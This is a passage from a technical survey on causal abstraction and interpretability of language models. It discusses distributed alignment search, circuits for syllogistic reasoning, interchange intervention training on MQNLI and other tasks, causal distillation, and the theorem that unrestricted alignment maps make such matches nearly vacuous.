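The two groups also read the MLP result differently. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% as a failed search, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues would rather measure how much of the model's preference for the right name is lost, because a few components that each remove half of it could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reply that this measure can show a large loss when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the loss is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer. Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs gave almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

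In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues' most practical criticism is that such a direction probably wouldn't work for any other facts, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The published MoNLI accuracies also lack separate test examples, because they were measured on training data.

The toy network shows that the basic objection is sound. An effect on the output proves that a direction *can* control the answer, but the question about NLI is whether BERT normally works out the answer that way. Wu and colleagues are right that the proposed test can reject good directions. Even so, not every successful swap explains the network's usual behavior.

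Later work mostly tries to separate the harmful cases from the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's normal states into harmless ones, which don't affect its behavior, and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how an alignment can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that steers the output, creating the illusion of a feature. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the whole vector at the same place. A whole-vector swap does not activate a dormant direction, so an effect that appears only with the learned direction is suspect. By this standard, even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse looks doubtful, because it changed more answers than the whole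 vector did. The same paper notes that causal abstraction becomes empty if the alignment can be any function, which is a reason to restrict the search to rotations.

For MoNLI, a fair version of this comparison would pair each base with a source so that both contain "not" or both lack it. Otherwise, swapping the whole vector also changes the negation, and we should expect it to do worse than swapping along a good direction. The MoNLI search also used the vectors that pass between BERT's layers, which resemble the residual stream more than the inside of an MLP, so it was less exposed to the problem found in GPT-2.

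*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a causal study of negation in NLI, raises the related worry that a learned subspace may carry the source example's label instead of the intended variable. Perfect accuracy on MoNLI's word relation would rule this out if the swaps included enough pairs in which only one example contains "not", like the earlier pair with elms and pugs.

### Circuits for syllogisms and longer deductions

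Research on newer language models more often looks for *circuits*, small sets of components that together perform a task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 Medium for the circuit behind simple syllogisms. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should prefer "C" to "B". They replaced the second "B" with a new letter, which breaks the argument, and then restored internal states from the original run to see which ones brought back the right answer. They found a process with four stages:

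1. Early attention heads favor "B", because "All A are" was followed by "B" in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that "B" occurs twice.
3. One head in the middle of the network suppresses "B".
4. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the text, where it becomes the prediction.

To test the circuit, Kim and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages. Performance fell when they did this to the circuit's heads and recovered when they left only those heads intact. The circuit also worked when numbers replaced the letters or "each" replaced "all", so it isn't tied to one set of symbols.

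The circuit is less independent of meaning. With real words and true premises, it was enough to recover much of the model's performance. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", it was still necessary but no longer enough. Changing the subject of the argument, which shouldn't matter, didn't affect the model's average preference for the right answer when the terms were letters, but weakened it when they were real words. Kim and colleagues think that other attention heads, which encode knowledge about the world, interfere with the circuit.

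They also tested all 15 syllogistic forms that are valid without further assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which GPT-2 Medium scored above 60%, none of which contains a negation. The model scored below 50% on eight forms, and only 4% on one of them, so it lacked a general ability to reason with syllogisms.

Kim and colleagues point out that even the successful process is closer to correcting a mistake than to applying a rule of inference. Suppressing the repeated term gives the right answer in their test because every argument in it is valid. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", the same process would favor "C", which doesn't follow. Adding invalid arguments would help show whether the model's answer depends on how the premises connect or only on which term occurs twice.

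Pythia and Llama models with 410 million to 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, and two Qwen models suppressed the repeated term at a different position. The larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 100% with letters and 90% with false premises. Much larger models can also do well on formal syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) reports perfect formal performance for some of the 14 large language models tested.

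Meaning and logical form also interact inside a larger model. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model Kim and colleagues tested. At each layer, the researchers computed a direction for "valid" and another for "plausible" by subtracting the average vector for one judgment from the average for its opposite. Adding these directions to the model's internal states had almost no effect in early layers but controlled the corresponding judgments almost completely in late ones. As in the dispute over DAS, showing that these directions can change a judgment doesn't establish how the model normally reaches it, and a late direction might represent only the finished answer.

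*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) studies deductions with several steps and reports that attention heads in the early and middle layers retrieve facts and rules, while those in higher layers combine them. Disabling these heads hurt performance much more than disabling random ones, both on tests of deduction and on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and problem solving. The loss on MMLU suggests that the heads do more than deduction. Disabling the heads shows that the model depends on them, but researchers would need swaps with a predicted outcome, like those on MoNLI, to identify which premise, rule or relation each head handles.

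## Training a model to follow a chosen causal model

Probes, swaps and DAS all leave the network's weights unchanged. When a swap produces the wrong label, researchers count a failure and go on to the next pair. But the causal model also gives the correct label, which can be used to train the network. Geiger and colleagues did this in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, and they call the method *interchange intervention training* (IIT). Geiger's (2023) dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, distinguishes an "analysis mode" of causal abstraction from a "training mode". DAS belongs to the analysis mode. IIT, which belongs to the training mode, fixes a variable's location in advance and changes the network until the variable is there.

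### From a test to a training signal

IIT works as follows:

1. Choose a variable V of the causal model and a location L in the network that should hold it.
2. Run the network on a base input, with the state at L replaced by the one from a source input.
3. Make the matching swap in the causal model and note the label it gives.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that this label becomes more probable.
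5. Repeat with many other pairs, while also training the network on the ordinary task.

In the notation used for swaps earlier, the loss that IIT tries to reduce is

L_IIT = Σ CE(N_{L←s}(b), C_{V←s}(b)),

summed over bases *b* and sources *s*. The total loss is L_task + λ·L_IIT, where L_task is the penalty for wrong labels on ordinary inputs and λ sets how much the swaps count. For NLI, Geiger and colleagues gave both parts the same weight.

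Training programs adjust weights by *backpropagation*. They start from the output and work backward, calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. In a swapped run the output depends on two inputs, so the calculation splits in two at the swap. Let h_L be the overwritten vector, h_rest the other vectors in the same layer, and θ the weights below that layer. Then

∂Loss/∂θ = (∂Loss/∂h_L) · (∂h_L(s)/∂θ) + (∂Loss/∂h_rest) · (∂h_rest(b)/∂θ).

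The first term is the correction passed back through the network's computation on the source input, and the second is the correction passed back through its computation on the base. Weights below the swap receive both corrections because the network used them on both inputs, while weights above it receive only one, as in ordinary training. The source correction trains the network to store V at L in a form that also works in other sentences. The base correction trains the rest of the network to work with whatever value is at L.

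### An example with two inputs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method on the same task as in the DAS example, deciding whether two statements *p* and *q* are both true. True is again 1, false is 0, and a positive output means "both true":

- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The causal model has a variable V₁ for the first statement and V₂ for the second, and it returns "true" if both are true. The alignment matches V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. On ordinary inputs the network makes no mistakes:

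| *p*, *q* | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output after one IIT update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.95 |

With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V₁ makes it true in the causal model. V₂ is already true, so the answer is "true". In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0.45 and leaves h₂ at 0.50. The output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false".

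The swap fails because each neuron also responds slightly to the other statement. When both statements are true, these two contributions of 0.05 raise the total just above 1. A swap can remove them and leave the network in a state, (0.45, 0.50), that none of the four inputs produces.

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. The network gives the correct output for 26 of them, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. Four of the six failures are near misses, with an output of exactly 0.

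One update on the failing swap repairs all six. The published weights fit a single step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, and the network becomes:

- h₁ = 0.5012p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5512q
- output = 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ − 0.9488

The same swap now gives about +0.13, so all 32 swaps are right, and so are the four ordinary answers. The correction reached the weights by two paths. The weight of 0.45 rose to 0.5012 because of the source, where *p* was true, and the weight of 0.5 rose to 0.5512 because of the base, where *q* was true. The weights of 0.05 didn't change because they multiplied inputs of 0. No weight in this network receives both corrections, since h₁ and h₂ have separate weights. In BERT the same weights process every token, so most weights below the swap receive both.

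DAS could have addressed a mismatch like this by searching for new axes along which the swaps succeed. IIT instead keeps the axes and changes the network, so it is useful only to someone who wants a network with that structure and doesn't need to know what the original network computed.

### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss for a single swap can't be negative, and it is zero only when the network gives the causal model's answer. If the sum over all pairs is zero, every term must be zero, so every swap has the result the causal model predicts, as the definition of causal abstraction requires.

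The little network is a counterexample to the converse. After the update every swap gives the right answer, but the output of 0.13 corresponds to a probability of only about 53% for "true", so the loss is still well above zero. Cross-entropy gets close to zero only as the network becomes completely certain. Geiger and colleagues consider it an advantage that the converse is false, because nobody expects a real network to reach a loss of exactly zero.

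The guarantee also holds only if the swaps cover every possible pair of inputs. The small network has 16 pairs, but MQNLI allows more than 10²⁶ examples and therefore more than 10⁵² pairs. That is too many to run, so the evidence for a trained BERT has to come from interchange intervention accuracy on a sample of swaps, preferably between examples that weren't used in training.

### BERT on MQNLI

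The NLI experiment uses the hardest split of MQNLI, although the paper's section heading says "MoNLI". The earlier swaps had suggested that BERT represents some relations between phrases, but only for a subset of the examples. Geiger and colleagues predicted that BERT would solve the task perfectly if they taught it to represent such a relation fully.

They chose a single variable, the relation between the two *quantified verb phrases*. These consist of the verb with its adverb and its object, as in this contradictory pair:

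- Premise: Every baker *happily eats some stale bread*.
- Hypothesis: Some angry baker does not *eat some bread*.

The first phrase entails the second, so the variable has the value "entailment". The causal model computes this value, then uses it and the remaining words (the subjects, their quantifiers and the negation) to determine the label.

Suppose the source has these phrases the other way round, with "eats some bread" in the premise and "happily eats some stale bread" in the hypothesis. The relation between them is then reverse entailment. With that value in the base, the premise is that every baker does the more general thing, and the hypothesis is that some angry baker doesn't do the more specific one. The hypothesis could be true but doesn't follow, so IIT trains BERT to answer "neutral". The correct label for the base sentences as written is still "contradiction", so BERT can learn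 to answer "neutral" only by basing its answer on the swapped vector.

Geiger and colleagues placed the variable in the vector above the premise's verb, trying layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They drew 50,000 base examples from the training set and paired each with 20 sources, for a total of a million pairs. For about half of the sources, they tried to make sure the swap would change the label. They trained for at most five passes through these pairs.

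They compared IIT with three other ways of training the same model:

| Training | What BERT receives besides the labels of ordinary sentence pairs |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing |
| Multi-task | The correct relation between the verb phrases, which a linear classifier has to predict from the aligned vector |
| Data augmentation | New sentence pairs, made by replacing the base's two verb phrases with the source's, with labels from the causal model |
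| IIT | The causal model's labels for swaps of the aligned vector |

Multi-task training amounts to a probe that can also change BERT's weights to make the relation easier to decode. Like an ordinary probe, it doesn't require the rest of the network to use that information.

IIT brought both label accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy to nearly 100% when the variable was in layer 6 or higher. Label accuracy was lower when the variable was in the first few layers. From layer 6 upward, the best models combined IIT with multi-task training. Data augmentation also gave perfect labels, but those models had very low interchange intervention accuracy. Standard training on whole sentences had brought BERT to only 54.5% on this split in 2021.

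### Perfect labels without the imposed structure

The augmented BERT correctly labels sentences with withheld combinations of parts, so it fully meets MQNLI's behavioral standard for systematicity. But swapping the vector above the premise's verb seldom has the effect the causal model predicts. Evidently, a network can solve the task without storing the relation there.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that IIT is necessary for a model that is both accurate and interpretable. But the augmented model's low accuracy under the swaps is weak evidence that the structure is missing from the whole model. The swaps replace one whole vector at a location that the researchers picked for IIT, and nothing in augmentation trains BERT to use that location. The augmented model might store the relation elsewhere or along only some directions of that vector, where a wider search or DAS could find it.

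The augmentation result also weakens the explanation that motivated the experiment, which was that BERT made mistakes because it represented the relation only in part. That explanation predicts that teaching BERT the relation should remove the mistakes. IIT did remove them, but this doesn't show that the partial representation caused them. Augmentation removed them too, without putting the relation in the chosen place, so something that both methods supply could explain the improvement in both cases.

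A likely candidate is information about the withheld combinations. In the small logic example from the fair generalization tests, the training sentences included T ⇒ ¬F and F ⇒ εT, and T ⇒ εT was in the test set. Suppose we apply IIT with the value of the right side as the variable. We take T ⇒ ¬F as the base and F ⇒ εT as the source, and replace the base's state for the right side with the source's. The network now combines a T on the left with a state that came from εT, and it is trained to output "true", the causal model's answer. This trains the network on the combination in the test sentence without using the sentence as an input, whereas data augmentation would add the sentence itself to the training data.

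So neither method tests what BERT would do with the original training data alone. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this for augmentation, which they describe as removing the generalization problem. IIT also removes much of the problem, but less directly. Its training never includes the withheld sentences as inputs, so the network has to learn from the swaps that a state built in one context means the same in another, and then process the new words accordingly.

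IIT's extra supervision also makes its results hard to compare with the earlier ones. BERT scored 88.5% on this split in 2021 with labels for many kinds of phrases. In the IIT experiment, it received no separately labeled phrases, and the causal model had one intermediate variable. But the labels for a million swaps depend on that variable's value in the source, so they provide a lot of indirect information about it. By the 2019 definition, the task isn't fair without information about the intermediate steps, and IIT supplies some of it. A useful control would limit the swaps to combinations that already occur in the training sentences, or give BERT the same number of extra labels for a variable unrelated to the task.

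The variable also covers only one step of the composition tree. Working out how "happily eats some stale bread" relates to "eat some bread" takes separate comparisons of the nouns, adjectives, quantifiers, verbs and adverbs. IIT checks the result, but not how BERT computes it or combines it with the negation and the subjects. A network could do either with a memorized list and still pass every swap.

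### Choosing the location

The poor results in BERT's lowest layers suggest that a variable has to be assigned to a location where the network can have computed it by that point. The vector above the premise's verb has to collect information from both sentences, and in the first layers BERT has had few chances to combine it. IIT then trains the network to do something it can't do well, which seems to interfere with learning the labels.

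The results also depended on the layer, which is some evidence that IIT does more than add information. The causal model supplies the same labels for the same pairs whichever layer the researchers choose, so the choice shouldn't make a difference if only the labels matter. The layer therefore matters at least to how well BERT can use the labels.

Geiger and colleagues had similar trouble with other networks. In an image network, they had to place each variable directly above the part of the image it described, and layers near the output didn't work. In a navigation task, the choice of location had a large effect on accuracy, and so did the way they paired bases with sources, which they left for later research.

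Intuition is an unreliable guide to the right layer. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that swapped reasoning rules, such as conditional statements, in GPT-2 and two newer models. The researchers had expected models to collect information in early layers and apply rules in later ones, but in GPT-2 the swaps worked in the early layers and mostly failed in the later ones.

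### Digits and navigation

Data augmentation already yields perfect labels on MQNLI, so IIT can't improve on them. Two other experiments in the paper are better tests of whether IIT helps a network generalize.

The first uses pictures of four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer to the digit the network should report. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. In the training data, certain digits never appear in certain positions. For example, the top-right digit is never 1, 2 or 3. The causal model has one variable for each digit, and the network is ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

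| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | Swaps right, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 99.6% | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 99.4% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.6% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT, swaps only within a position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Standard training failed completely, probably because the network had never had to report certain digits from certain positions, such as a 2 from the top right. Multi-task training also failed completely, even though it taught the network to identify every digit in the training pictures.

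The last row is the most informative. The successful version of IIT also swapped states *between* positions, so that the state for a digit at the bottom left could go to the top right. These "typed" swaps teach the network to handle a 2 at the top right, a case missing from the training pictures. When Geiger and colleagues allowed only swaps within the same position, test accuracy fell from 93.9% to 0.1%, even though the network had learned its training swaps almost perfectly. The network therefore generalized only when the swaps imposed the causal structure on the withheld combinations as well as the familiar ones.

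Augmentation pasted digits from one position into another, so it supplied nearly the same information as IIT did. IIT's advantage of three percentage points is small, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs for this task. Still, the result suggests that swapping states can help a little more than rearranging pictures. Geiger and colleagues note that some digits remained rarer than others in some positions even in the augmented data, which may explain the difference.

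Augmentation also produced a high interchange intervention accuracy here, unlike on MQNLI, probably because of the architecture. ResNet processes neighboring parts of an image together, so its early layers keep the information about a digit at that digit's position, and a ResNet that solves the task has few other places to store it. Even standard training reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 88.8% on swaps between training pictures. BERT can move information between any two words at every layer, so two accurate copies can store the same relation in different places.

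The second experiment uses ReaSCAN, in which a network receives a grid and a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, and produces a sequence of actions. The causal model first identifies the target's size, color and shape, then computes the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The test data contain cases withheld from training: a yellow square, a small cylinder, a target to the southwest, or a route of more than ten actions. The table gives the share of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

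| Training | New color | New size | New direction | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

Teaching the network which information to store helped with colors, but not with sizes. IIT helped with both. For new directions, neither method worked alone, and a network trained with both still failed on about 85% of the commands. The network had seen southward and westward distances separately, so a system that computed and used the two distances as the causal model does should have been able to combine them. The best network's interchange intervention accuracy on this split was only 11.8%, so it hadn't learned to follow the causal model there.

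These results are evidence that IIT can improve generalization where standard training fails. But the paper doesn't compare IIT with data augmentation on ReaSCAN, so the results don't establish that IIT is better than adding data with the same information.

### Using another network as the causal model

IIT needs a causal model that gives the correct label after every swap. MQNLI has one because exact rules determine its labels, but SNLI and MultiNLI don't have one. In *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, a talk on this research, Potts (2022) listed as an open question whether IIT could work with a causal model that is only approximate and covers only some examples.

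One way around the problem is to replace the rules with a second neural network. *Distillation* trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) also swap states inside the teacher, make the matching swap inside the student, and train the student to give the same output as the teacher.

In their example, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". After the states above the second word are swapped, the teacher fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad". Training then makes the student more likely to predict "pizza", without anyone having to specify what the swapped states represent.

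The teacher was BERT with its 12 layers, and the students had six or three. Wu and colleagues distilled the students on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them on several tasks, including MultiNLI. The scores for the students with swaps cover several choices of which layers to match:

| Model | Layers | Text for pretraining or distillation | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (teacher) | 12 | 3.3 billion tokens | 84.7% |
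| Published student, no swaps | 6 | 3.3 billion tokens | 82.1% |
| Student without swaps | 6 | 0.1 billion tokens | 79.0% |
| Student with swaps | 6 | 0.1 billion tokens | 79.5% to 79.7% |
| Student without swaps | 3 | 0.1 billion tokens | 71.6% |
| Student with swaps | 3 | 0.1 billion tokens | 72.8% to 73.0% |

The swaps added less than one percentage point for the larger student and about 1.4 points for the smaller one. These are averages over 15 runs, and the gains appear for every choice of layers, so they are probably real. More text made a bigger difference. On GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes MultiNLI, the average for the six-layer student rose from 75.8 to 77.1. (The paper's "+1.77%" is a relative increase.)

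A higher score on MultiNLI is not evidence of more systematic reasoning, because shortcuts work well on that benchmark. Causal distillation trains a student to compute answers the way its teacher does, so if BERT accepts a hypothesis because it reuses the premise's words, its student should learn to do the same. Testing teacher and student on HANS or MoNLI would show whether distillation with swaps transfers such errors more faithfully than ordinary distillation does.

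### Parts of the network that IIT doesn't check

IIT only swaps states at the locations that the researchers chose. The rest of the network can affect the answer in ways that the causal model doesn't describe. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, discuss a network that should compute 3x + 2. A simple version of the problem has three hidden values:

- h₁ = x, aligned with the causal model's variable
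- h₂ = x, not aligned with anything
- h₃ = −x, not aligned with anything

The output is 3h₁ + 2 + h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ and h₃ cancel out, the network is always right. It also passes every swap at h₁. For example, with a base of 1 and a source of 4, the output becomes 12 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is correct. But if we swap h₂ instead, the output changes from 5 to 8, although no variable in the causal model corresponds to h₂.

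Gupta and colleagues therefore extended the method to *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT). It also swaps states at locations U that have no counterpart in the causal model, and penalizes the network if its answer changes:

L_strict = Σ CE(N_{U←s}(b), y_b),

where y_b is the correct answer for the base. They used it to build 86 small Transformers that contain known circuits, so that researchers can test whether their methods for finding circuits find the right ones. For most of these, the target came from a tool that turns a short program into a Transformer.

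On 16 of the tasks, they compared SIIT with plain IIT. Both kinds of network had perfect interchange intervention accuracy on validation data, but swaps at locations outside the intended circuit often changed the output of the IIT networks and had little effect on the SIIT networks. Perfect accuracy at the aligned locations therefore doesn't show that a network works the way the causal model does, even if the network was trained to do so.

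SIIT also has limits. When Gupta and colleagues replaced states with their averages, only the intended parts of the network affected the answer, but other parts also did when they used zeros instead. They say the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable test because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the network normally produces. The networks are also very small, and each does a single task.

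To apply the strict version to MQNLI, researchers would have to add a term to the loss and also assign a location to every step of the tree before they could declare the remaining locations irrelevant. With only one variable aligned, the causal model still lets every other word influence the label. Swapping the vectors that carry the subject's quantifier or the negation should therefore change the answer, and nobody has identified where those vectors are.

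### Later uses of the idea

Since the MQNLI experiment, researchers have mostly applied IIT in other fields. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) combines IIT with swaps along learned directions, as in DAS, to train a model that matches images with text. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents IIT as a way to make a network ignore variables that shouldn't matter. The source then differs from the base only in an irrelevant variable, and training penalizes the network if the swap changes its output. For NLI, such a swap could use two sentence pairs that differ only in a name or adverb that appears in both sentences of each pair.

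Other work uses swaps to train a description of the network without changing the network. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) does this with pairs of prompts, one with a certain feature and one without. It learns a map that isolates the feature, extending DAS from rotations to nonlinear transformations. The extra flexibility also makes it easier to find a match that doesn't reflect how the network works.

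Two recent methods for training language models to reason keep the principle of IIT but intervene on text. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) edits a piece of evidence and trains the model to keep its reasoning the same up to the first step the edit affects and change it from there on. It also edits the question, so that the reasoning has to depend on the question. Text is easier to check than vectors because a person can read an edited step and judge whether it still follows.

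*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) explains why ordinary examples aren't enough for this purpose. It compares two ways in which a model might produce an input X, a written rationale R and an answer Y. In the faithful one, the model derives the answer from the rationale. In the spurious one, it gets the answer from the input directly and adds the rationale as decoration. For every faithful model there is a spurious one that produces exactly the same texts with the same probabilities, so no amount of imitation can tell a student which of the two to become. They differ only if someone changes the rationale to some other text *r*:

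- faithful: P(Y | do(R = r), X) = P(Y | r)
- spurious: P(Y | do(R = r), X) = P(Y | X)

Here "do" means that we set the rationale ourselves instead of letting the model write it. The faithful model's answer follows the new rationale, and the spurious model's answer doesn't change. Similarly, the augmented BERT predicts the MQNLI labels perfectly, but training on labels alone didn't require it to keep the relation between the verb phrases in any particular place.

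## What a match with a causal model can prove

The swapping experiments all rest on the inference that if swaps inside a network have the effects a causal model predicts, the network computes its answers the way the causal model does. DAS made matches easier to find by letting researchers rotate the vector space before swapping, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complex recodings. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may recode a network's states in any way they like, a match reveals almost nothing about how the network works.

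### A theorem about unrestricted maps

An *alignment map* φ translates the vector in a layer into new coordinates. The swap exchanges some of these coordinates between base and source, and the inverse map translates the result back into an ordinary vector:

h_new = φ⁻¹[swap(φ(h_b), φ(h_s))]

The map has to be one-to-one so that it can be undone. When researchers swap whole vectors, φ changes nothing, and in DAS it is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

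- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, even though there are infinitely many.
- Different inputs produce different vectors in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some vector that makes the network give that output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in a suitable order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
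- The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues show that a Transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding. The third could fail for a language model with a huge vocabulary, but an NLI model has only two or three labels. BERT mainly has trouble with the last, because it usually makes some mistakes.

A small case shows how the proof works. Take a network that has memorized the labels of the four sentence pairs about the dancing girl. Its vector in some layer identifies which pair it has received and nothing else. We choose a map that gives each vector two coordinates, both equal to the number of the pair:

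| Pair | Premise → hypothesis | Word relation | Label | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dancing → moving | entailment | entailment | (1, 1) |
| 2 | moving → dancing | reverse entailment | neutral | (2, 2) |
| 3 | not dancing → not moving | entailment | neutral | (3, 3) |
| 4 | not moving → not dancing | reverse entailment | entailment | (4, 4) |

We then let the first coordinate stand for *lexrel*, the word relation in INFER. The definition allows this because the pair's number determines the word relation.

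With pair 3 as the base and pair 2 as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 3). No sentence pair has these coordinates, so we can choose which vector φ⁻¹ maps them to. INFER would take reverse entailment from pair 2, reverse it because pair 3 contains "not", and output "entailment". So we choose an unused vector that makes the network output "entailment". Once we do the same for the other 11 mixed combinations, every swap succeeds. A network with a memorized list now matches the negation rule perfectly, but only because we wrote the right answers into φ⁻¹.

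The full proof does this layer by layer. Unused vectors are always available, because small changes to a vector that clearly favors one output don't change that output. Each output therefore has a region of vectors that produce it, and ordinary inputs and swaps use only a tiny part of that region.

### Powerful maps on untrained networks

The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested this on the equality task from the DAS experiments, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared selected single neurons, linear maps of the kind DAS uses, and nonlinear maps made from a reversible neural network.

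For the algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the two judgments, the linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while the nonlinear map was nearly perfect in all three. Whether the network seems to keep the two judgments apart in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex map also reached over 80% in the first layer of a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

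They found the same with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the book. The algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. The largest model began to get these sentences right only after about 3,000 training steps, but a nonlinear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes a network that answers correctly. The accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's progress more closely.

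Two further results show where this stops working. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. The theorem guarantees a match for this algorithm, but accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the nonlinear map got over 99% of those 1,000 right, presumably by memorizing them.

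The other result is more useful in practice. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but used names from the training data. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. The random split had hidden this problem, as random splits do for NLI models.

Sutter and colleagues call the general problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they can match the network to any algorithm. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex the maps should be. The same difficulty arose in the debate about probes and control tasks.

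### Which matches explain something?

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem with an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever we can map its states onto the program's states, then almost anything runs any program. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the system must also affect one another in the way the program requires. His answer is harder to use against the new theorem, because every swap in the theorem's matches does have the predicted effect.

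Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They even grant that an unrestricted match is enough for a network to implement an algorithm, in a minimal sense, because it lets us control the output through the algorithm's variables. But they deny that every such match explains much. We usually want an explanation to tell us what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried or after further training, and a contrived map is little help with that.

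They give the example of a circuit for the equality task with two internal values:

- D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is 1 if the two pairs are alike, and 0 otherwise.

The output is a copy of D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. Define B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise. In normal operation, B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit therefore seems to contain a judgment about the first pair, D₁, and one about the second, B₂, as the natural algorithm does. If we change D₁ while holding B₂ fixed, D₂ has to change too, and the output changes as that algorithm predicts.

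No rotation could produce this match. Suppose we swap D₁ from 1 to 0, using a source that has the same D₂ as the base. D₂ then has to change from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, depending on its starting value. A swap in a rotated space would shift D₂ by the same amount in both cases, so it can't produce both changes. Restricting the maps to rotations therefore rules out this match, and most people would agree that the circuit doesn't really judge the second pair separately.

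The difference matters for prediction. A child who solves the task by judging each pair and comparing the judgments should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the directions apart. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task. This supports linear maps as a working assumption, but doesn't show that they are always right. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, for instance, stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude, which a linear map can't separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

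The choice of maps also affects what we can say a network represents. On the account that Geiger and colleagues follow, an internal state represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong about the property. For the word relation in BERT, probes provide evidence about the first condition and swaps about the second. To test the third, we would look for sentences in which BERT's state encodes the wrong relation between two words and BERT gives the wrong label as a result. If any map were acceptable, the memorized list would also count as using a word relation, so saying that BERT uses one would not distinguish it from the list.

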